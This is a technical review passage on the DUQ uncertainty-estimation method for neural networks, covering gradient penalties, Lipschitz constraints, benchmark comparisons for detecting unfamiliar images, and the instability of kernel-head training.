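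Two moons is an artificial dataset of two interleaved crescents of points in a plane, one crescent per class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small DUQ network on 1,000 points and plotted its certainty across the plane. Without a penalty, certainty was high even far from the data. The one-sided penalty did not help, and patches of high certainty still extended beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high only close to the crescents and low in the gap between them. This result also required a short length scale, between 0.05 and 0.5, although longer ones gave the same accuracy. In a plane, the penalty leaves only one direction unconstrained at each point, far fewer than in images, so this is a much easier test.

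For images, they trained networks on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST and tested them on the digits in MNIST. They chose λ using NotMNIST, a dataset of letter images. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Penalty weight λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
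| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The penalty raises AUROC on MNIST by at most 0.007, which is about the standard deviation between runs (0.004 without the penalty and 0.007 with it). At penalty weights of 0.2 or more, AUROC is lower than without the penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe the effect as a slight improvement on a dataset pair where performance was already very strong.

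The evidence is stronger for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers of SVHN.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax head | 94.1% | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 94.2% | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 ± 0.013 |

Without the penalty, the kernel head was worse than an ordinary softmax head at detecting house numbers. The penalty raised the kernel head's AUROC by 0.066, to 0.021 above softmax, but lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because images within a class vary widely, which makes the network more likely to collapse different images onto one centroid.

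For CIFAR-10, they chose the penalty weight λ without using any unfamiliar data. They picked the value for which the certainty score best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images, and report that it also worked well for detecting unfamiliar images. This avoids having to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but the evidence comes from only one pair of datasets. They report results for the one-sided penalty only on two moons, so it is still unclear whether the two-sided form is essential for images.

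### Training cost and alternatives

One pass through the training data took 21 seconds with a softmax head, 27 seconds with DUQ and no penalty, and 103 seconds with the penalty. The penalty slows training because it contains a gradient with respect to the image, which has to be differentiated again with respect to the weights. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found DUQ slower to train on other hardware, at 3.68 milliseconds per training image compared with 1.14 for softmax. Classifying an image took about the same time with either, since the penalty is used only during training.

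Penalising the gradient of the features themselves, or of each kernel value separately, would constrain more than one direction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues thought either might be preferable in principle. Calculating a full matrix of derivatives takes a lot of computation, so they estimated its size from the gradients of random combinations of the outputs. This sometimes worked on the two moons dataset, but the estimates were too noisy for larger datasets. The practical reason for using the gradient of the summed kernel values is that it needs no such estimate.

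They also tried a reversible feature extractor, whose layers can be run backward to recover the input, so it cannot discard any information. It gave strong results on the two moons dataset. On images, it needed an unreasonable amount of memory, and they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it. They took this to suggest that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why image networks work.

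A year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation in a network with residual connections. They described the penalty as slow, difficult to optimise and sensitive to its weight in the loss. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances by dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A residual layer computes x + h(x), where x is its input. If h has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the layer scales distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

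These bounds multiply across layers. For ten layers with L = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.001 and the upper bound is 58, which is a weak guarantee. In practice there is often no guarantee, because the lower bound for each layer, 1 − L, is negative when L exceeds 1. Postels and colleagues got their best results by letting each weight matrix stretch vectors by a factor of 6 to 9, far above that limit.

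The 2021 paper compares two older models with Gaussian process heads, whose uncertainty also depends on distances between features. Their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN were 0.959 and 0.958 with the constraint, and 0.498 (no better than guessing) and 0.876 without it. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint because the constrained models used a wide residual network, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections.

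*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) also attributes the difficulty of training DUQ on larger datasets to the gradient penalty, and uses spectral normalisation instead. Researchers still use this combination to counter feature collapse, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

### Whether stronger regularisation gives better uncertainty

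If the penalty works by preventing collapse, increasing its weight should improve the certainty scores, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this for DUQ and three other methods. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with a range of penalty weights and evaluated them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For each network, they measured how well the certainty score ranked predictions from most to least likely to be correct.

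For DUQ, the correlation between the penalty weight and the quality of this ranking was −0.83, so stronger penalties tended to go with worse rankings. For a method that makes the network reconstruct the image from its features, the correlation was +0.76. DUQ's penalty weight had no clear relationship with its AUROC when the MNIST networks were tested on images of clothing and of characters from other alphabets.

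The first result concerns errors on distorted familiar inputs, since rotated digits are still digits. The second directly concerns collapse and is consistent with the flat AUROCs for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Neither result comes from repeating the CIFAR-10 against SVHN comparison, in which the penalty helped most.

Postels and colleagues ran DUQ on that pair, but they chose the penalty weight by validation loss, and the best weight was 0. Validation images are all familiar, so validation loss favours a weight of 0 whenever the penalty makes classification harder, even if it helps the model reject unfamiliar ones. Their AUROC of 0.843 is therefore best compared with van Amersfoort and colleagues' 0.861 for DUQ without a penalty, and is little evidence of how DUQ performs with one.

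Distance-based constraints may fail to track uncertainty because Euclidean distance between images has little meaning. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change more pixel values than replacing a small object in it. A network that preserved pixel distances would then place the shifted copy farther from the original than the image with the replaced object.

### Bi-Lipschitz networks under DUQ's head

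A gradient penalty only encourages the bi-Lipschitz property. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, built a network that has it by design and placed it under DUQ's head. They start from a network G whose output is a convex function of its input y, and define F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/2β. The features of x are then

f(x) = argmax_y [y · x − F(y)] + αx

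This function stretches every distance by a factor of at least α and at most α + β. In one dimension with G = 0, the maximum is at y = βx, so f(x) = (α + β)x, the steepest slope allowed. If G curves very sharply around 0, the maximum is at a y close to 0 and f(x) is close to αx, the shallowest slope allowed. Training adjusts G, which sets the slopes between these limits. Computing f requires solving an optimisation problem for every input, and each step of the solution takes roughly ten times as much computation as a pass through an ordinary network.

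With α = 2, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) get features at least 2,000 apart, so the extractor can no longer discard x₂. But DUQ applies its class matrices after the extractor, and they could still remove the difference. The lower bound also applies within a class, so two very different images of the same class cannot both have features close to one centroid unless a class matrix brings them together.

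On the two moons dataset, with α = 2 and β = 4, the region of high certainty fitted the crescents more tightly than DUQ's. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi chose the settings with the highest accuracy and, among those, the largest α, so they needed no unfamiliar data to make the choice. The results for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST follow.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
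| DUQ | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| DUQ's head on the new network | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

The network in the second row used α = 0 and β = 3. With α = 0 there is no lower bound, so a guarantee against collapse cannot explain the improvement on images. The improvement may come from the upper bound or the different kind of network. The baseline is also weak, since van Amersfoort and colleagues' convolutional DUQ reached 0.948 on MNIST without any penalty.

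### Lipschitz training for prototype classifiers

An upper bound alone is useful for a different purpose, resistance to small deliberate changes in an image. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) applies one to a deep network with a GLVQ head. Its composition theorem assumes that the feature extractor stretches distances around an input x by at most a factor L. If the head gives the same label to all features within a distance ε of the features of x, then the whole classifier gives the same label to all inputs within ε/L of x. This is because the features of any such input are at most L · ε/L = ε from the features of x.

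For a nearest-prototype head, ε is half the difference between the feature vector's distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest correct one. If those distances are 3 and 1, ε is 1, and with L = 2 the label cannot change within a distance of 0.5 from the input. Reducing L does not necessarily widen this radius, because halving all features and prototypes halves both L and ε and leaves ε/L unchanged.

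To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training input x to get a neighbour y, and penalise

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

They first train the extractor with this term and an ordinary linear head, then freeze it and fit one prototype per class. The table gives results for a target L of 0.032. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The stretch is the average factor by which the extractor changed the distance between an input and its noisy neighbour.

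| Dataset | GLVQ accuracy, ordinary extractor | GLVQ accuracy, Lipschitz training | Pairs over the limit | Mean stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 55% | 0.041 |

The extractors often exceed the target, so ε/L is not a certified radius, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Lipschitz training still helped on MNIST. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, the GLVQ classifier with Lipschitz training kept 52.9% accuracy, while every classifier without it fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 the benefit depended on the attack. Under an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, the average change needed was 0.194 with or without Lipschitz training.

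This penalty is one-sided, so a constant extractor incurs no penalty. Khan and colleagues describe this as the degenerate limit as L approaches 0 and rely on the classification loss to keep the classes apart, but that loss does not keep unfamiliar inputs away from the prototypes. In the two-feature example, an extractor that returns 0.03x₁ meets the target of 0.032 everywhere and still gives the same output for (1, 1000) and (1, 0).

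*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further and argues that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse. It cites a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, a function's values cluster more tightly around their mean as its Lipschitz constant falls. This shrinkage is harmful when the network meets the bound by shrinking some directions much more than others, because shrinking the directions that the labels do not depend on affects classification least. Uniform shrinkage would be harmless, since a proportionally shorter length scale would restore every kernel value. Khan and colleagues tested only altered images of known classes, so they did not measure how Lipschitz training affects the rejection of unfamiliar ones.

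## How well DUQ detects unfamiliar inputs

In 2020, DUQ detected unfamiliar images better than a softmax network with the same architecture on two standard pairs of datasets. Compared with an ensemble of five networks, DUQ was clearly better on one pair and roughly equal on the other. In comparisons from 2021 and 2026, DUQ scored slightly lower than stronger softmax networks.

### The comparisons of 2020

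Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ with three other kinds of methods. A deep ensemble trains several softmax networks from different random starting points, averages their outputs, and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty score. The Mahalanobis detector fits Gaussians to the features of an already trained softmax network and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the spread of the features. The likelihood-ratio detector uses generative models, which learn how probable an image is, to separate the probability of the foreground from that of the background.

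DUQ's feature extractor for Fashion-MNIST was a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and for CIFAR-10 it was a ResNet-18. The single softmax networks and ensembles in the table used the same architectures with a linear head.

| Method | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
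| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Ensemble of 15 | – | 0.942 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.942 | – |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |

DUQ's figure for Fashion-MNIST is an average of five runs. The paper does not state the number of runs for the ensembles or for the CIFAR-10 results. On CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.006 between DUQ and the ensemble of five is smaller than the spread reported for either (0.013 and 0.008), so the two perform about equally well.

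The last two rows come from Ren and colleagues (2019), who used different networks. Their ensemble of five scored 0.839 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.861 in the table, and van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. DUQ's lead of 0.013 over the Mahalanobis detector is smaller than this 0.022 difference, so it is weak evidence that DUQ is better. The likelihood ratio's lead over DUQ is larger, at 0.039, but the method relies on generative models, which take more compute to train and cannot be used to predict whether a classifier will label a familiar image correctly.

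An ensemble detects an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree or are individually uncertain. If one network assigns 99% probability to class A and another assigns 99% to class B, their average is an even split with high entropy, but if both assign 99% to A, so does the average. On the two moons dataset, every member learned nearly the same diagonal boundary between the crescents, so the ensemble was uncertain only along that line and confident elsewhere, even far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that ensembles did better on CIFAR-10 because more complex images allow more varied solutions.

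DUQ's advantage over an ensemble comes after training. It was about four times as fast as the ensemble in use, and it needs to store only one network. Training DUQ with the gradient penalty takes about as long as training five softmax networks.

Two details of the test set-up prevent artificially high scores. Batch normalisation used statistics from the training data, because a test batch containing only digits would otherwise be easy to recognise from its own statistics, and unfamiliar inputs seldom arrive in whole batches in practice. The unfamiliar images also received the same pixel scaling as the familiar ones.

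### Choosing the settings without the test data

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale σ based on validation accuracy, and they concede that this may not give the best value for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The penalty weight λ can't be chosen by accuracy, because accuracy tends to fall as the penalty grows and would therefore favour little or no penalty. Choosing λ by AUROC on MNIST, the source of the unfamiliar test images, would give DUQ an unfair advantage, because anyone with access to those images in advance could train a classifier to tell them from clothing. For Fashion-MNIST, the DUQ paper therefore chose λ using a third dataset, NotMNIST. The best weight for NotMNIST, 0.05, was also the best for MNIST, which the paper takes as support for this procedure.

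That support is weak, because a weight of 0.5 did equally well on NotMNIST. With that weight, DUQ would have scored 0.932 on MNIST instead of 0.955, which is still well above the ensemble's 0.861 but below DUQ's score with no penalty.

For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort et al. chose λ using only familiar validation images. They prefer this method because a suitable third dataset may not exist, for example when the unfamiliar input is a rare traffic situation or a scan showing a new disease.

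### Rejecting the least certain inputs from a mixture

AUROC doesn't measure whether the classifier labels familiar images correctly, so Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran a second test that covers both classification and detection. They combined the familiar and unfamiliar test sets, rejected the images the model was least certain about, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every remaining unfamiliar image as an error. They repeated this at different rejection rates to plot a curve of accuracy against rejection rate.

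Fashion-MNIST and MNIST have 10,000 test images each, so a perfect classifier that rejects nothing scores 50%. It reaches 100% by rejecting the 10,000 digits. A real classifier that rejects half of the images might keep 9,000 pictures of clothing and 1,000 digits. If it labels 8,700 of the clothing pictures correctly, it scores 87%.

DUQ did better than the ensemble of five in this test, although the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%). On CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN, the two performed about equally. SVHN has about 26,000 test images, so even a perfect system has only 28% accuracy on the mixed set before it rejects any images, and it must reject 72% of them to reach 100%.

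These mixtures contain far more unfamiliar images than most classifiers would meet in use. With 10,000 pictures of clothing and only 100 digits, DUQ's 760 labelling errors on clothing would outnumber the digits by more than seven to one. The curve would then depend mostly on how well the score separates the classifier's labelling errors from its correct labels, and the ensemble's higher accuracy would count for more.

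### Comparison with SNGP and DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a larger network, a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, and averaged the results of 25 runs. They added two image sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as unfamiliar data. Their comparison includes the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process. It also includes their own method, DDU, which scores unfamiliarity by the density of training features around an input.

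| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ has the lowest figure in every column. It trails softmax by only 0.007 on SVHN but by 0.035 on CIFAR-100, about ten times the reported margin of error. Van Amersfoort is also an author of this paper, so unfamiliarity with DUQ probably doesn't explain the gap.

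DUQ's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.927 in 2020 to 0.937 here, but the softmax network's rose more, from 0.906 to 0.944. Vaze and colleagues found the same pattern in open-set recognition, where training the softmax network better removed most of the specialised methods' lead.

DDU's results show that distances in feature space can still be useful with the larger network. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features, so it needs neither kernel outputs nor moving centroids during training. It also uses spectral normalisation instead of DUQ's gradient penalty. Because both the head and the constraint differ, comparing the two methods cannot show which difference limits DUQ's performance.

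### Detecting errors on corrupted images

Images can also become unfamiliar gradually, for example through noise or blur, while still belonging to the known classes. The certainty score should then fall when the classifier starts making mistakes. Postels and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, using a ResNet-50 and averaging five runs.

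Here, AUROC measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect predictions. The table's second measure ranks predictions by certainty and compares accuracy among the most certain ones with that from a random ranking. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods in the table, randomly switches off units while the network is in use and averages the resulting predictions.

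| Method | Accuracy on clean images | AUROC for errors | Quality of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 |

DDU, the best single network in the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, is the worst here at finding errors. DDU scores an image by the density of features around it, which indicates whether the image looks familiar but gives little indication of whether the predicted class is right. DUQ's loss depends on the labels, which may be why its score finds errors better than DDU's, though not as well as softmax entropy.

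These figures may understate how well DUQ can detect unfamiliar inputs. Postels and colleagues chose the penalty weight by validation loss, which, like choosing it by accuracy, can result in little or no penalty. Their DUQ network was also less accurate, at 86.0% compared with 93.2% in the 2020 paper and 94.6% in the study by Mukhoti and colleagues.

### Different tasks and larger images

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that no single measure of uncertainty is best, because a method can do well on one task and poorly on another. They tested 19 methods on 13 tasks, including detecting corrupted images, predicting errors and matching the disagreement between human annotators.

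A high AUROC for house numbers is no evidence that DUQ's certainty score would work well for other purposes, because a method can do well at one task and poorly at another. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was the best at recognising moderately corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage vanished at the next level. It was also very poor at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Temperature scaling greatly improved the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but it was no better than an ordinary softmax network at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be correct.

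DUQ was tested only on CIFAR-10 because of memory and stability problems on ImageNet. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of at most 0.5, so DUQ's CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to its performance on larger images.

The findings on corrupted images may not carry over either. On CIFAR-10, the scores became worse at predicting errors as the corruption grew and accuracy fell. On ImageNet, nearly all the scores predicted errors about as well on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones.

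### Results from 2026

Hofman and colleagues published a newer comparison in 2026 with their software package *probly*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. They used CIFAR-100 as the near unfamiliar data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places as the far data.

The credal wrapper was one of the strongest methods. It takes the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble's members assign to each class and measures uncertainty from these ranges.

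| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Area under the accuracy-reject curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | 0.992 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.991 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.995 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.997 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.997 |

The last column covers only familiar images, and the methods hardly differ there. DUQ is again worse than softmax at detecting unfamiliar images. The gap of 0.010 on the far data is within the variation between runs, but the gap of 0.015 on the near data is several times larger than that variation. The credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks as the ensemble, so its higher AUROCs come entirely from measuring uncertainty differently.

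The next table compares DUQ with a single softmax network in the three studies that trained both on CIFAR-10 and reported AUROCs for unfamiliar images.

| Study | Network | Runs | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | ResNet-18 | not stated | SVHN | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet | 25 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet | 25 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.859 |
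| Hofman and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 3 | CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.857 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 3 | Four far datasets | 0.912 | 0.902 |

The choice of unfamiliar data explains part of the disagreement. The 2020 paper tested CIFAR-10 networks only on house numbers, while in the later studies DUQ falls further behind on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training set. DUQ's lower accuracy may contribute to this gap. Mukhoti and colleagues found DUQ 1.4 percentage points less accurate than softmax, and Vaze and colleagues found that less accurate classifiers tend to be worse at detecting unknown classes.

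Hofman and colleagues also trained for longer, with 200 passes through the data compared with 75 in 2020, and started with twice the learning rate. They kept DUQ's published length scale of 0.1 and penalty weight of 0.5, which may no longer be the best values under the new training setup. Tuning them again might narrow the gap, but having more settings to tune than a softmax network is a practical disadvantage of DUQ.

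SNGP's position relative to DUQ also changes, from 0.052 ahead on CIFAR-100 in the 2021 study to 0.010 behind in the 2026 one. The studies used different networks and scores. Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of SNGP's averaged prediction, whereas Hofman and colleagues used only the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between sampled predictions. When they measured disagreement only by whether the samples favoured different classes, SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563. The choice of score can therefore affect a ranking of methods as much as the trained network does.

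In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate both DUQ and DDU as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the CIFAR-10 results support this only for DDU. DDU's advantage may also be limited to small images. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues report an AUROC on near data of 0.681 for DDU and 0.777 for softmax, and give no results for DUQ.

### Choosing which examples to label

DUQ did better in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects the examples for which it most needs labels. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds, retraining the network every time. Averaged over all rounds and five runs, DUQ's accuracy was 82.4%. A softmax network reached 79.4% with randomly chosen images and 81.5% when it chose images whose two most probable classes were closest in probability. An ensemble reached 84.3%.

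DUQ may suit active learning because its score is low for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. Hofman and colleagues found that in active learning, scores combining both kinds of uncertainty generally worked at least as well as scores for epistemic uncertainty alone. Part of DUQ's lead may also come from learning more from the same number of images. That was part of the ensembles' lead, since they already did well when the images were chosen at random.

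The result did not hold for tabular data. On a dataset of letters described by numerical features, with 26 classes, DUQ averaged 20.2% accuracy over ten runs, while a softmax network reached 93.4% with randomly chosen examples. On an artificial dataset with five classes, DUQ reached 80.3% and the softmax network reached 87.5%.

DUQ failed to learn the letter classes, reaching only 20% accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about its certainty score. SNGP and two other methods also stayed below 30% on this dataset. The settings may partly explain DUQ's low accuracy, because its networks used the same length scale, centroid size and penalty weight as for CIFAR-10, although the inputs and the feature extractor were completely different.

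## Why kernel heads are unstable to train

DUQ's failure on the letters dataset shows how hard a kernel head can be to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the old difficulties of training radial basis function networks to saturating gradients and unstable centroids, and they report that DUQ's loss and slow moving average make training stable. Later users mostly confirm this on datasets with ten classes, using the published settings. However, the remedies depend on choosing a length scale, learning rate, averaging speed and starting values that work together.

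### Saturation under a squared-error loss

Take one dimension and let r be the distance between an input's projected feature and the centroid of its class, so that K = exp(−r²/2σ²). A squared-error loss for the correct class is (1 − K)². The slope of K is −(r/σ²)K, so by the chain rule the slope of the loss is

2(1 − K) · K · r/σ²

With squared-error loss and a Gaussian kernel K = exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from a feature to a centroid and σ is the kernel width, gradient descent pulls a feature toward its correct centroid with strength 2K(1 − K)r/σ². This pull peaks at about r = 1.5σ and then vanishes, because K shrinks much faster than r grows. A badly misplaced input therefore gets almost no correction, although its loss is close to the maximum of 1. The push away from a wrong centroid, 2K²r/σ², also vanishes with distance, so the loss is nearly flat for a feature far from every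 centroid.

DUQ's logarithmic loss for the correct class is −log K = r²/2σ², and its pull is r/σ². The logarithm contributes a factor of 1/K, which cancels the K in the kernel's slope. For a wrong class, the loss −log(1 − K) gives a push of

(r/σ²) · K/(1 − K)

Close to the wrong centroid this is about 2/r, whatever the length scale. Far away it fades as the kernel does.

| Distance r | σ = 0.1: squared-error pull | Logarithmic pull | Logarithmic push | σ = 0.5: squared-error pull | Logarithmic pull | Logarithmic push |
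|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 5 | 38 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.95 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.94 | 4 | 0.63 |

With squared error, a feature at distance 1 receives almost no gradient when σ is 0.1 but a nearly full-strength gradient when σ is 0.5. The logarithmic loss gives a usable gradient at both values of σ, but it is 25 times larger at the smaller one, so a learning rate that suits one value may be far too high or too low for the other.

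### A logarithm that can still saturate

The cancellation is mathematically exact, but van Amersfoort's code first computes K and then passes it to the binary cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a neural network library. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch replaces K(1 − K) in the gradient with 10⁻¹² whenever it is smaller than that, which happens at distances beyond 7.4 length scales. At 8 length scales, the pull has about 1% of its proper strength, and at 10 it is practically zero.

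Gradients are very weak at the start of training on Fashion-MNIST. The code draws each centroid coordinate at random with a standard deviation of 1 and sets σ to 0.1, so the features begin at least about 10 length scales from a typical centroid. At that distance, gradient descent hardly changes the network. But the moving average that updates the centroids doesn't depend on the gradient. With γ = 0.999, it closes 0.1% of the gap between a centroid and its class mean in each batch. If we ignore the spread of the features, 300 batches shorten a gap of 10 length scales to 7.4, where the gradient becomes strong again. If this calculation is right, the centroid updates end the initial saturation in less than one pass through the data. That would help to explain why van Amersfoort and colleagues found training robust to initialisation.

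The CIFAR-10 version starts closer to its centroids. Its centroid coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and its class matrices have small random entries. If the extractor's 512 features have a mean square of 1, they begin about 4.5 length scales from the centroids, where the pull is at full strength.

### Training on the distances themselves

Computing r²/2σ² directly, without an exponential, avoids the problem. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, do this. They say that researchers had discounted radial basis outputs because of a "widely-held belief" that the gradients vanish, and they propose the loss

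L = d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, M − d_j)

where d_j is the distance to class j, y is the correct class and M is a margin. The weight on d_y is always 1, so the pull does not weaken because a class is already ahead. LeNet-5's competitive loss does weaken it. With a penalty of 1 for the correct class, 10 for one wrong class and a constant j of 4, LeNet-5's loss pulls with a strength of only 0.05.

"Vanishing gradients" can also refer to saturation either in an exponential output or in the activation functions before it. LeNet-5 has no exponential in its output, so its distances do not saturate, but its gradients could still vanish at the flat ends of the activation functions just before the output. Habib Zadeh and colleagues use no activation functions that saturate.

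They also recount that Simard and colleagues replaced LeNet-5's distance output with softmax and reported slightly higher accuracy and faster optimisation. This result is better evidence of a practical drawback than the general belief, though it doesn't cover Gaussian kernels. Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained a distance output successfully on MNIST, where accuracy barely changed over a wide range of margins, but they didn't test a harder dataset.

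### Centroids that follow the features

A DUQ centroid is an average of features, and the loss pulls those features toward the centroid, so each changes the other's target. Suppose a feature starts at 1 and its centroid at 0. Each gradient step moves the feature 10% of the way to the centroid, and the centroid then closes a share 1 − γ of the remaining gap. With γ = 0.999, they meet at 0.01, so the feature moves nearly the whole distance. With γ = 0.9, they meet at 0.47. With γ = 0, the centroid jumps to the feature after one step, and they meet at 0.9.

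If the average updates quickly, the pull therefore disappears before the network has learned much. If two classes begin with overlapping features, their centroids soon overlap too, and only the push can separate them.

A fast average is also noisy. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 12.8 per class, so a class's average in one batch varies by about 28% of the class's spread. The table shows how much of this variation reaches the centroid if the network is held fixed. The last column shows how slowing the average makes the centroid lag behind features that keep changing.

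| γ | Random variation of the centroid, relative to the class's spread | Lag behind features that move 0.0001 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.6% | 0.10 |

When σ is 0.1, a lag of 0.10 equals one length scale and lowers the kernel value to 0.61, even if all the features of the class coincide. A slow average therefore requires slowly moving features, so the choice of γ depends on the learning rate and the length scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* states that DUQ users must balance these same three settings. It reports that training first succeeded with a pretrained feature extractor, and only later, after careful tuning, with the whole network.

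Another remedy is to update the stored quantities in separate stages. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), each centroid is a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix. The algorithm keeps a moving average of the covariances during one stage and replaces the stored matrices only when that stage ends. It updates the relative frequencies of the centroids in a similar way and holds them fixed during the other stages, so that all the training points use the same values. Fixed codes, as in LeNet-5 and Class Anchor Clustering, remove the feedback entirely.

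### Why the centroids drift outward

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also report that their set-up pushes the centroids farther away at each minibatch, without reaching a stable point. To see why, suppose there are two classes and the features of each form a single point. When a class's point is at its own centroid, there is no pull toward that centroid, but there is still a push away from the other one. The point therefore settles slightly beyond its own centroid, where the pull and push balance. The moving average then moves the centroid outward, which weakens the pull, and the push moves the features out again.

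The overshoot is 0.21σ when D is 2σ, 0.031σ when D is 3σ and 0.0013σ when D is 4σ. With γ = 0.999, each centroid moves a thousandth of this distance per batch. In this example the drift slows sharply as D grows, but it has no end point because the push never reaches zero.

Weight regularisation supplies one. It adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, which favours smaller weights and so smaller features. To see the effect, replace it with a penalty of (κ/2)z² on each feature z, measured from the midpoint between the classes. The centroids stop moving when they coincide with the features and the push equals the inward force κD/2. Solving for D gives

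D = σ √(2 ln(1 + 2/κσ²))

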